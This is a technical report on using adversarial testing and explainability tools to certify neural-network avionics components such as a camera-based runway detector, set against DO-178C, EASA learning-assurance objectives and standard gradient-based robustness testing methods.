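# Adversarial testing and explainability tools for learned avionics components: maturity and fit with certified toolchains

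## Learned components and the aircraft development toolchain

A learned component is an avionics function whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules a programmer wrote. In most current projects it is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the network's coefficients, called weights, from random starting values until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Aircraft makers want such components for jobs that are hard to program, such as finding a runway in a camera image.

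Developers build avionics other than learned components with a certified toolchain, the set of tools for requirements, modelling, code generation, compilation and testing that authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept for the purpose. The name is loose, because authorities certify the aircraft product, while developers qualify the tools or check their outputs. Machine-learning researchers have built other software for probing neural networks, including adversarial testing tools, which search for inputs on which a network fails, and explainability tools, which give people information on how a network produces its outputs. Few of these tools come from the certified toolchain, and an engineer who wants to use them has to know how much weight a certifier would give their output.

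### A runway detector as the example

Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a camera-based landing aid for small aircraft and studied it with the FAA for a year. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes it in unusual detail.

A forward-facing camera takes six images a second, each 3000 by 4096 pixels. A first neural network finds runways in the image and draws a box around each. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected one, the software crops the area around its box and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels. From that crop, a second network estimates six numbers: the two coordinates of the point where the runway's edges would meet, three angles, and the distance in pixels to the runway threshold. It also outputs 21 numbers describing the uncertainty in those six. Four copies of this second network, each with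 about 2.25 million weights, are trained from different random starting weights and run in parallel. Disagreement among them is a warning that the image may be unlike the training data.

Everything after that is ordinary code that looks up the runway's real width in a database, computes where the aircraft is relative to the runway, and smooths the result from frame to frame.

The training data came from 14 airports and, together with the validation images, comprised over 200,000 labelled photographs and 30,000 synthetic images. In flight tests in Florida in March 2021, the system mostly gave good guidance, including on runways absent from its training data. On two approaches, however, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never locked on to the correct one. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the two ends of a runway. On another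 approach, it slightly underestimated distance and height because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong.

*Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, reports that Airbus also demonstrated a learned runway detector for automatic take-off on an A350, with safety pilots on board and a radio landing system as backup.

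A learned component's weights do not change in flight. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, call a model static if its structure and parameter values stay fixed after training. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a joint study by engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and others, gives practical reasons for keeping the weights fixed. A network that kept learning in service would no longer be the version under configuration control, it could pick up behaviour that nobody had assessed for safety, and pilots could not count on it to act as it did in their training. Operators can still collect data in service, but the developer retrains the model on the ground and submits the new version for recertification.

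### How conventional avionics software earns acceptance

DO-178C is the industry standard for developing airborne software. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following it is an acceptable way to meet the airworthiness rules for software, but not the only one. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also allows alternatives in Europe, provided they ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Anyone who wants to certify a neural network will probably need to use an alternative.

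Safety engineers start by assigning each function an assurance level based on how severe the consequences of its failure could be, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how rigorous development must be, and it can change with how a system is used. If a runway detection system only advises a pilot who can see the runway in daylight, wrong guidance without a warning is a major failure, and Balduzzi and colleagues put the guidance function at level C. If the system steers an autonomous landing, the same error could crash the aircraft, so the guidance function is assigned level A. The function that detects the runway is level D in both cases.

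For example, the landing aid has a monitor, written in conventional code, that rejects poor-quality images. Suppose it must reject any image whose brightness is outside the range 30 to 140. An engineer records this in a requirements database and links it to the system requirement above it. A designer refines it into low-level requirements, perhaps in a modelling tool. A programmer or a code generator produces a few lines of source code containing an "if" statement, and the database links those lines back to the requirement. A static analyser checks the source for errors without running it. A compiler turns it into machine code, and a test harness runs that code on the flight computer or an equivalent, with brightness values inside the range, outside it and at its limits.

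The next step is structural coverage analysis, in which a coverage analyser records which parts of the code the tests executed. The tests come from the requirements alone, so an unexecuted branch means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something no requirement calls for. Higher levels require more thorough coverage. Tests must execute every statement at level C, take every decision both ways at level B, and at level A also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

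According to AVSI, the whole approach depends on this pairing. Tests against requirements support the claim that the software does what it should, and examining its structure supports the claim that it does nothing else. The safety assessment assumes that work done to the rigour of the assigned level has removed the design errors that matter, and nobody assigns a failure probability to the code.

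### What a neural network breaks

Development starts with requirements. Balduzzi and colleagues give eleven sample requirements for the software item that holds the second network, none of which describes what a runway looks like. Two are ordinary software requirements, such as a limit of less than 5 milliseconds for one pass through the network. Two name the outputs. The other seven limit the conditions under which the item must work, such as the runway being completely visible, brightness between 30 and 140, and distance between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles. Such conditions make up a learned component's operational design domain.

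Developers use a network because they cannot fully specify the task. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that no text or model can describe every way a runway may appear across sensors, weather and light, so developers complete the specification with example images. AVSI does not accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because the set may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the component will meet.

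Traceability is also lost. An auditor can trace the "if" in the brightness monitor to a requirement, but cannot do this for any one of the network's 2.25 million weights. Training set each weight to reduce an average error over all the images, and each weight helps process every image.

Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it no longer indicates how thoroughly the network has been tested. The code that runs a network is a small set of loops that multiply and add, and every image goes through the same loops. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Any photograph would do this, whether it shows a runway or a river with two bridges.

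Researchers have proposed replacements, the best known of which is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test set activates. This measure at least varies from test to test, because a neuron's output can be zero for a given image even though the arithmetic runs at every neuron. AVSI reviewed three studies that proposed such measures and was not persuaded, because each defined its own criterion and none established how the criteria rank against one another or relate to the coverage measures that certifiers already use. The studies did show that it is easy to generate inputs on which a network behaves incorrectly, which supports searching for failures more than it supports measuring neuron coverage.

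Testing alone also cannot practically provide as much confidence in a complex learned component as DO-178C provides in conventional code. Schweiger and colleagues list this among the basic incompatibilities in their review of earlier work.

A good deal survives all the same. The program that executes the network is normal software, and DO-178C applies to it. So do configuration management and quality assurance. Balduzzi and colleagues went through the DO-178C objectives one table at a time and noted what a network adds to each. The rows that change most are these:

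| Activity | Output for conventional software | Addition for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Requirements, architecture, source code, executable | Dataset requirements, training and validation data, network design, weights |
| Design review | Review records, trace from low-level to high-level requirements | Review of the network design and of the data |
| Code verification | Static analysis report, trace from code to requirements | Analysis of the network's performance, including robustness |
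| Testing | Results of requirement-based tests on the target computer | Results on a reserved test dataset, in the training environment and on the target |
| Verification of the tests | Structural coverage report | Analysis of how well the test data cover the requirements |

Robustness, in the third row, means keeping outputs within requirements when inputs change within a stated range.

### The W-shaped process

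Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the left side running down from requirements to code and the right side running up from code tests to system tests. In a joint 2020 report, EASA and Daedalean extended the V into a W. EASA regards the report as a first major step in defining learning assurance, its term for the planned actions that give confidence that errors in a data-driven learning process were found and corrected. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains the steps in the W.

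The first V covers learning. On its descending side, the team writes requirements for the learned component, then collects and labels data and splits them into training, validation and test sets. It sets the performance measures, candidate network designs and computing environment, then trains models and selects the one that performs best on the validation data. On the ascending side, the team evaluates that model on the test set, which it has not used for any earlier choice, and studies the failures for the safety assessment.

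The second V covers implementation. Going down, engineers convert the trained model into an implemented model that the aircraft's computer can run, which may involve a different programming language, compiler and processor. Going up, they check the implemented model's execution time, memory use and accuracy on the target hardware, independently review whether the data were right for the requirements and correctly used, and then verify the requirements themselves. The division between the two Vs of the W matters because evidence about the trained model does not automatically hold for the implemented one.

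Balduzzi and colleagues followed these steps for the runway system as a rehearsal. They left out the test set because of its cost and because the design was still changing. They converted the networks with Apache TVM, an open-source compiler for machine-learning models, and ran them on a graphics processor in software they did not intend to meet DO-178C. Their project is good evidence that a team can carry out the process, but much weaker evidence that the resulting products would satisfy a certifier at level C.

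### Two questions for the tools

Adversarial testing and explainability tools come in where requirements, traces and coverage have stopped working. The tools address two questions.

A test set samples typical conditions and may omit unusual ones, such as a river with two bridges. Search tools look for cases where the model fails, by altering an image slightly or by steering a simulated flight towards hazardous situations. Formal verification tools try to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. All of these methods need a definition of failure, which is harder to write when requirements are thin.

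Developers have to investigate what a neural network relies on. Vidot and colleagues observe that conventional code does not raise this question, because requirements and traces already account for each line. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred parts of the runway crops and measured how much the network's position estimates worsened. In nearly all cases, blurring the runway worsened the estimates far more than blurring the background, as it should. But heatmaps from approaches to the Swiss airfield of Buochs showed that the surroundings became more important, and the runway's corners less so, as the aircraft came closer. An accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this, and it is a reason to worry about airfields with different surroundings.

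### Four tests of maturity

A published tool may be anything from a student's experiment to an industrial product. Four tests help to place it.

- Is it maintained and versioned? Someone must fix its faults and issue numbered releases. Daedalean's data store records the exact tool version and settings behind every automated step so that engineers can recreate the result. That is of little use if the tool no longer runs.
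- Has it been checked against known answers? A search that finds no failures may mean a sound network or a poor search. The way to tell is to run the tool on cases where the right result is known independently, such as a network with a planted fault.
- Has it been used on a realistic avionics component? Size matters here. AVSI describes a proof method that worked on a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The runway crop alone supplies 49,152 input values (128 × 128 pixels in three colours).
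- Has its output earned certification credit? Credit means that an authority accepted the result of an activity as evidence that a required objective is met. A research project with an authority's name on the cover does not count.

A tool can pass these tests in any order. Apache TVM has numbered releases and has run the networks on a real aircraft, but that project did not seek certification credit for its output. Depending on how the developer intends to use its output, a tool may also need to be qualified for that use under DO-330, the tool qualification standard.

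The last test is the hardest to pass, and the closest case so far concerns a method more than a tool. Collins Aerospace replaced a heavy computation that recommends cruising altitudes with a compact neural network. It chose a level D function because the pilot always makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins submitted test results and described the network, its operational design domain and its training, and that the FAA agreed in a formal Issue Paper how such evidence could show compliance. The agreement establishes which evidence can count for one advisory function, but it does not give credit to a particular testing or explainability tool.

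## What aviation authorities ask about robustness and explanation

EASA's main guidance on what the developer of a learned component must show is Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The 283-page paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work with one as a team (Level 2). It sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company asking for approval. For many objectives, it also suggests a way to meet them, called an "anticipated means of compliance".

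These objectives are not binding. EASA describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and does not guarantee that meeting them will lead to approval. It can still bring them into a project through a Certification Review Item, a formal document in which the agency and an applicant settle points that existing rules do not cover.

EASA is preparing binding rules in two steps. It published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). This notice proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. A second NPA will tie them to the existing aviation regulations (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA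 still had to answer the comments on the first.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent.

The objectives below are numbered as in Issue 2. These numbers may change, since EASA's slides on the NPA show some ethics objectives moving into the human-factors and explainability groups, so a certification plan should cite the issue along with the objective number. The content of the objectives seems less likely to change, and EASA's 2026 summary of its framework still includes robustness testing in AI assurance.

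### Stability and robustness

EASA splits what engineers loosely call robustness into several objectives, according to what changes.

Under LM-11, the applicant analyses what happens when some training data are replaced, labels contain errors or training starts from different random weights. A developer who trains several copies of a network from different starting weights, as Daedalean did, already has part of this evidence.

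LM-12 concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise. The applicant verifies that the trained model stays stable across the whole operational design domain, including normal conditions, edge cases, where one condition is unusual, and corner cases, where several are unusual at once.

LM-13 covers adverse conditions, such as fog or snow in front of a camera. EASA also wants tests with inputs from outside the operational design domain, and "adversarial" test cases, which do not come from the requirements but may still disrupt the component's behaviour. Daedalean's river with two bridges would be one such case. Adversarial testing tools fit here more clearly than anywhere else in the text.

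EASA suggests that formal verification tools could help find such cases by using optimisation to imitate an adversary looking for a damaging input. The developer could then add these inputs to the data and retrain. EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that current ones appear limited to local evaluations, meaning the neighbourhood of particular inputs. It also warns that fixing a model after the final test may invalidate the test data and force the applicant to collect a new, independent set. It therefore makes sense to do most of the searching before using the test set.

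IMP-09 repeats the stability objective for the implemented model, and IMP-10 repeats the robustness objective, but the tests suggested under IMP-10 leave out adversarial cases. Under a literal reading, an applicant could find failures in the trained model, fix them, and never replay the same inputs on the aircraft's computer. Replaying them takes little effort and would support IMP-06, under which the applicant verifies that conversion has preserved the model's defined properties.

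Under LM-16 and IMP-12, the applicant evaluates performance for every pair of operating parameters, such as brightness with distance. This keeps the number of tests manageable, because ten parameters with three bands each have 59,049 possible combinations but only 405 pairings of bands, and one test covers many pairings. But pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as a low sun, a wet surface and a parallel taxiway.

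EASA gives no figures for stability or robustness. Under LM-02, the applicant chooses the measures and their acceptable levels, which EASA says generally depend on the use case. EASA's only constraint on the size of the disturbance is that it should be representative of the operational design domain. EASA expected MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, to refine the guidance on LM-13.

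### Generalisation

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as it did in development. Under LM-04, the applicant must provide a numerical bound on the gap between the error measured in development and the error expected in operation. Under LM-14, the applicant must then check this bound against the test data.

EASA gives a classic bound as an example. With probability at least 1 − δ,

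gap < √( [ d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / N )

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the model family can fit. More data tightens the bound, and a more flexible model loosens it.

For a very simple model with d = 10, trained on 10,000 examples, the bound at 95% confidence is about 9 percentage points. For a network the size of Daedalean's, with 2.25 million weights, getting the bound below 10 percentage points would take some 1.6 billion training images, assuming d is about equal to the number of weights. Daedalean had around 230,000 images in all. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

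EASA suggests deriving the bound from testing instead. If 10,000 test images are independent of training and of one another, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) implies that the true failure rate is no more than 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, at 95% confidence, however large the network is. This requires a large extra set of labelled images.

Both kinds of bound assume that images in service come from the same distribution as the images in the data, and both describe an average over typical inputs. A network can have an excellent bound and still fail on a rare image that an adversarial search would find in minutes, so evidence for LM-04 cannot replace evidence for LM-13.

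### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA divides explainability by audience. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, while operational explainability is for the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

For development, the applicant lists who needs explanations (EXP-01) and what for (EXP-02). EASA names three purposes: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting leftover bias, and supporting the absence of unintended behaviour. The last is also one purpose of structural coverage for conventional code. EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network's inner workings transparent enough, so explanations have to provide some of the missing transparency.

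They can do so only in part. The Buochs heatmaps gave Daedalean's engineers a specific behaviour to investigate, but if they had always highlighted the runway, they would have reassured the engineers only about the images examined.

Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses the explanation methods. Some methods describe the model as a whole, for example by finding the images that produce the strongest response in part of the network. Others explain a single output, for example with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced that output. EASA gives these as examples for image-processing networks and does not say how good an explanation has to be.

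The next six objectives have little to do with explanation in the machine-learning sense. They call for equipment and functions in the aircraft:

- an indication of how confident the component is in its output (EXP-04);
- monitors that check inputs, outputs and confidence against their stated limits (EXP-05 to EXP-07);
- recordings from which people can later reconstruct what the system did (EXP-08 and EXP-09).

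In Daedalean's landing aid, the brightness monitor and the 21 uncertainty numbers would count towards the first two. A developer who buys a heatmap tool to meet the explainability objectives would still have to build all of this.

Whether pilots need explanations depends on how the system changes their work. Existing human-factors rules are enough at Level 1A, where EASA places an enhanced traffic display. They also seem to be enough for a display that only marks a detected runway for a pilot who can see it. The explainability objectives apply from Level 1B, which includes an assistant that recommends a diversion airport. Explanations must be clear (EXP-11) and help the pilot judge whether the recommendation is appropriate (EXP-12), with detail and timing that suit the task (EXP-13 and EXP-15). EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations, which rules out many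 explanations a system might show during a landing.

EXP-17 is the objective that matters most for explainability tools. Under it, the applicant ensures that each explanation is valid, but EASA proposes no means of compliance. A clear and timely explanation could meet most of the other objectives and still mislead the pilot if it gives the wrong reason for the network's output.

### The FAA and the industry standard

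The FAA puts more emphasis on the finished model and looks at six characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. Several roughly match EASA's objectives. For example, sensitivity is close to stability, and expected error is close to generalisation. The US approach is less settled overall. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on verification methods from a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned functions with confidence.

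The industry standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are drafting a common standard for both authorities, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It will cover the development and assurance of aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. The drafts have had several titles, so it is safer to cite the standard by number. The first release will probably cover only assurance levels C and D, although no such limit appears in EUROCAE's public listing.

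The FAA has objected that the draft gives too much weight to the development process and too little to the artefact that flies. The objection has some merit, because an assessor can run and measure a network, unlike a design document. But the measurements are only as good as the test data, and confidence in the data comes largely from the process used to collect, label and separate them. An applicant dealing with both authorities should plan to supply evidence about both the development process and the finished network.

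The target date for ED-324 keeps moving. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. In August it put a draft out for comment (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. In June 2026 EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

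EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting information and worked use cases at the end of June 2027, six months after the first edition is due. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due on the same date, which suggests that the first edition will not fully cover that technique. For now, an applicant cannot cite the standard as an accepted means of compliance and has to agree the evidence with the authority for each project, as Collins did for its cruise-altitude function.

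### Safety and security

The word "adversarial" causes confusion because it is also a security term. Suppose something white covers one corner of a runway and the detector misplaces that corner. If it is snow, this is a safety question, and the engineer asks how often snow lies like that and how large the detector's error can be. If someone has laid a sheet there on purpose, it is a security question. Frequency is then a poor guide because an attacker picks the worst spot, so the engineer asks who could reach the runway, what they know about the detector and what would stop them.

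Robustness testing and security assessment may involve the same pixels and the same tool for finding the weakness, but they support different arguments. An adversarial test under LM-13 supports a claim about robustness. EASA treats information security in a separate part of the Concept Paper, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on the security of AI-based systems, due at the end of 2026.

Aviation security already has an accepted practice, called refutation, that resembles adversarial testing. DO-356A (ED-203A in Europe), the industry standard on methods for airworthiness security, includes it. In refutation, testers try to disprove the claim that a system is secure, whereas engineers normally test to confirm that a system meets its requirements. Testers may attack the system as an intruder would (penetration testing) or feed it large numbers of malformed inputs (fuzzing). A serious attempt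 that fails raises confidence in the claim but does not prove it.

How much a failed attack raises confidence in the system depends on factors such as the testers' skill, their independence from the designers, their access to the system and the time they had. Reports of adversarial tests on neural networks should record the same factors. "No failures found" means little unless the report also gives the search method, the permitted changes to the input and the number of attempts. Refutation gives certifiers a familiar way to think about failed attacks, but a security result does not count as credit for robustness.

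### Turning "robust" into a testable requirement

No test could show that a detector violates the requirement "The detector shall be robust" unless the requirement also specifies an input range, an error limit and a pass rule.

In a simplified version of the landing aid, a network receives the cropped runway image and outputs the positions of the four runway corners. Conventional code then calculates the distance from the apparent width of the runway's near end. The operating limits below are Daedalean's, and the other values are illustrative.

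The error limit should come from what the aircraft can tolerate. Suppose the safety assessment allows a 10% error in distance, and the near end of the runway is 44 pixels wide in the crop. Distance is inversely proportional to apparent width. If the network places both near corners two pixels too far inwards, the runway appears 40 pixels wide, and the computed distance is 44/40, or 1.1 times the true one, which is the full 10% error allowed. With three pixels the error would be 16%. Sideways error matters less, because two pixels come to about 1.4 metres on a runway 30 metres wide. Distance error therefore sets the limit at two pixels per corner, which holds only while the near end is at least 44 pixels wide.

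To define the input range, the test can add the same brightness offset, from −20 to +20, to every pixel, provided the image stays within the permitted brightness of 30 to 140. The limit of 20 also needs a justification, such as measurements of how much the camera's exposure varies in flight.

The pass rule is the easiest part to get wrong. It has to count approaches rather than images, because successive images from one approach are nearly identical. If n independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Treating 3,000 images without a failure as independent trials would put that bound at 0.1%. But at six images a second and an approach speed of 70 knots, flying from 2 nautical miles to 0.3 produces about 520 images, so the 3,000 might come from only six approaches. Six approaches without a failure cannot rule out a failure on more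 than a third of all approaches. With 300 approaches and no failure, the bound is about 1%.

The requirement now reads:

> The detector shall place every runway corner within two pixels of its true position when the runway is entirely in view at 0.3 to 2 nautical miles and its near end is at least 44 pixels wide in the crop. This shall hold for any uniform brightness offset from −20 to +20 that keeps image brightness between 30 and 140. The test applies every allowed whole-number offset to every image from 300 independent approaches, and the detector passes only if no corner is more than two pixels off.

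At 5 milliseconds per image, the computation takes about nine hours. Flying and labelling 300 approaches would take far longer. Labels also contain errors, and if they are accurate only to half a pixel, the network's measured error in the test must be no more than one and a half pixels.

In EASA's terms this is a stability requirement under LM-12, since brightness fluctuates in normal service. Fog would need a separate requirement under LM-13. The applicant has to supply nearly every value:

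| Part of the requirement | Value in the example | What EASA's text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Distance, visibility and brightness limits | A duty to define them |
| Change to the input | Offset of up to 20 either way | It should represent the operational design domain |
| Error limit | Two pixels | The applicant sets it for the use case |
| Test cases | 300 approaches | Types of case to include and pairs of parameters to cover, but no sample size |
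| Pass rule | No exceedance | A duty to report performance to the safety assessment, but no threshold |

A detector could pass this test and still fail when a shadow falls across one corner, because the test shifts every pixel by the same amount. The engineer could widen the requirement to let each of the crop's 49,152 values vary separately by up to 20, but the number of cases would then grow from 41 to 41^49,152, which is more than any laboratory could run.

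## Testing a model with worst-case inputs

No laboratory can run all 41^49,152 cases, so an adversarial testing tool searches for the ones that cause errors. It starts from an image that the detector handles correctly, changes it within the permitted range, and keeps the changes that make the output worse. The search may need only a few hundred runs of the network, because each trial builds on the previous result.

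### From a permitted change to a traced failure

The work has four steps: choose the permitted changes, search for the worst one, confirm the failure, and trace it to a requirement.

The permitted changes can come from the requirement. In the pixel-by-pixel version of the brightness requirement, for example, no value may move by more than 20. The engineer also has to choose a quantity for the search to increase. For the runway detector, the main hazard is wrong guidance without a warning, so the search should increase the largest corner error while brightness stays between 30 and 140 and the four copies of the network still agree. Attacking only one copy may produce large errors that the disagreement check would have caught in flight.

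Confirming a failure mostly involves routine checks. Search tools usually work with fractional pixel values, but a camera produces whole numbers, so the engineer rounds the image, saves it, reloads it and reruns the network. Some failures disappear after this step. The engineer then checks that the label was right and replays the image on the flight computer, where the implemented model may give a slightly different answer.

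Tracing has four possible outcomes:

- The change lies within a range that a requirement covers, so the detector violates that requirement.
- The change could happen in the operational design domain, but no requirement covers it. A requirement is missing, much as an unexecuted branch can reveal one in conventional code.
- The change lies outside the operational design domain, and the question is whether a monitor rejects the image.
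- The label is wrong, and the data need correcting.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a similar procedure from ISO/IEC report 24029-1. The team states its robustness goals and measures, writes a test protocol, runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the goals are met. If they are not, the team returns to whichever step was deficient. In adversarial testing, it matters that the protocol is written before the tests are run, because the team could otherwise easily shrink the permitted range after seeing the failures.

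### Following the gradient

Suppose a toy component has three inputs and reports a runway whenever this score is positive:

score = 0.6a − 0.4b + 0.2c − 0.2

At a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the score is 0.08, so the component reports a runway. Each input may change by up to 0.1. The score falls fastest when a and c decrease and b increases. Changing each input by the full 0.1 gives the point (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) and a score of −0.04, so the component no longer reports a runway.

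The signs of the three coefficients were enough to find that point. In a neural network, the gradient plays the part of the coefficients. It is the list of slopes that give how fast the output changes with each input, and standard machine-learning software computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. The one-step method, known as the fast gradient sign method, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

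where x is the original input, ε is the largest permitted change to any one value, and ∇L is the gradient of the quantity to be increased, called the loss. In the toy example the loss is the score with its sign reversed.

Random noise is much less effective. Let u, v and w be the random changes to a, b and c divided by 0.1, each uniform between −1 and 1. The decision flips only if 3u − 2v + w is below −4, and the lowest possible value is −6. The combinations that satisfy this form a pyramid of volume 2/9 in one corner of a cube of volume 8, so random noise flips the decision with probability 1/36.

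The gap between worst-case changes and random noise widens quickly as the number of inputs grows. In the toy example, the worst change moves the score by 2.8 times the standard deviation that random noise produces. For a score that adds up 49,152 equally weighted inputs, the number of values in the runway crop, the ratio is 384, so random noise would practically never come near the worst case. Real networks are not linear and do not weight their inputs equally, but the same effect explains why a detector can pass thousands of noise tests and fail the first gradient search.

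The one-step method is exact only when the score is linear. For example, a component's score might depend on a single change t as 20(t − 0.05)² − 0.03, with t allowed between −0.1 and 0.1. At t = 0 the score is 0.02 and falls as t increases, so the method moves straight to t = 0.1. The score there is again 0.02, so the method misses the failure at t = 0.05, where the score is −0.03.

Projected gradient search, usually called PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

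xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. With a step size of 0.02, the first step lands in the dip. In the three-input example, steps of 0.04 lower the score from 0.08 to 0.032 and then to −0.016. The third step stops at the edge of the range, where the score is −0.04. Engineers normally repeat the search from several random starting points because a single run may get stuck.

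The search takes a moderate amount of computing time. If a forward pass takes 5 milliseconds and a backward pass about twice that, 40 steps from each of five starting points take 3 seconds per image. Testing all 156,000 images from the 300 approaches in the earlier requirement would take more than five days on one processor, but testing every tenth image would take about 13 hours.

### Searching without gradients

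Engineers cannot always get a gradient, because the implemented model may be a compiled program that only returns outputs, or a supplier may refuse to hand over the weights. In these cases they can use a black-box search, which needs only the model's outputs.

The simplest approach estimates each slope by nudging one input up and down by a small amount h:

slopeᵢ ≈ [ score(x with xᵢ + h) − score(x with xᵢ − h) ] / 2h

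Each estimate takes six runs for the toy component and 98,304 for the runway crop. At 5 milliseconds per run, the crop takes about eight minutes for a single step of the search. Practical methods therefore change many pixels together. If the tool shifts blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the crop has 192 adjustable values, and one estimate takes about two seconds. The search is coarser, but large blocks resemble shadows and snow better than isolated pixels do.

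Some systems output only a final decision, such as "runway" or "no runway". A tester can then start from an image that the system already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original image for as long as the system keeps failing. The tester can also run a gradient search on a similar network and try the resulting images on the real one. Failures often carry over, but not reliably, so finding none is weak evidence that the real network is robust. The second method suits aircraft projects well because the developer has the trained model and can replay its failures on the implemented one.

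### Patches, haze, glare and blur

A physical patch is a limited area of the scene whose content can be anything, such as a printed sheet laid beside a runway. The tool searches for the patch p that does most damage on average over many views:

maximise over p: average of L( image with p placed at view v ), over views v

Averaging is necessary because the patch's apparent size, angle and brightness change as the aircraft approaches. A pattern that works from only one position would affect a frame or two.

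Viewing geometry also limits the attacker. When the near end of a 30-metre runway is 44 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 0.7 metres across. A three-degree approach foreshortens the ground by a factor of 19, so a patch that fills five by five pixels in the image would be 3.4 metres wide and about 65 metres long on the ground. An attacker could lay a patch that size on an airfield, but not without being noticed.

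Natural changes need no attacker. EASA's page on the subject in the same 2024 report lists thermal and electromagnetic noise, blur from movement or poor focus, lost pixels or lines, changes in light, and fog, snow, rain or dirt. Each needs a model that says how it alters an image. A common one for haze is

hazy pixel = clear pixel × t + haze brightness × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where d is the distance to the object and β depends on visibility. With a visibility of 10 kilometres, the runway keeps about a third of its contrast at 2 nautical miles and 85% at 0.3. A uniform brightness offset cannot reproduce that, since haze affects distant parts of the scene more than near ones.

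Glare adds scattered light around the sun's position in the image and can saturate pixels so that they carry no information. Motion blur depends on how far the camera turns during an exposure. If an aircraft pitches at 2 degrees per second during a 5-millisecond exposure, the image smears by 0.01 degrees, which the engineer can convert into pixels for the camera being used.

These models have only a few adjustable parameters, so gradients matter less. Ten values each for visibility, sun direction, sun height and blur make 10,000 versions of an image. The network can process them in under a minute, but generating them realistically is harder.

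EASA describes the usual practice as plotting performance against the level of disturbance. Where performance becomes inadequate, an expert judges whether the images are still realistic. The method relies partly on chance because it tests a limited number of altered images. Formal verification avoids this by covering every change in a stated set.

Another kind of test uses changes with a predictable effect. If the tool mirrors a runway image, the corner positions should mirror as well, so nobody has to label the new image. But such changes can produce images outside the operational design domain. For example, turning an image upside down puts the sky at the bottom, which a fixed camera would not see in normal flight.

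### Choosing a toolkit

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) names two open-source libraries for generating attacks, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM developed. Its list of security toolkits also includes software for protecting training data, so being listed does not mean that a tool can search for failures.

Foolbox and AutoAttack are two other open-source attack tools. The US defence department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme produces test tools with common interfaces. One of them, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), simulates changes in images from cameras and other sensors.

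| Toolkit | Main function | Models it works with | Fit with the runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Gradient, black-box and patch attacks, plus defences | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn and others | Broadest choice, but the engineer has to select and justify the attacks |
| Foolbox | Gradient and decision-only attacks | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Mostly designed for classifiers, so corner errors need custom work |
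| AutoAttack | A fixed set of three gradient attacks and one black-box attack | Classifiers, mainly in PyTorch | Does not fit a network that outputs positions without changes |
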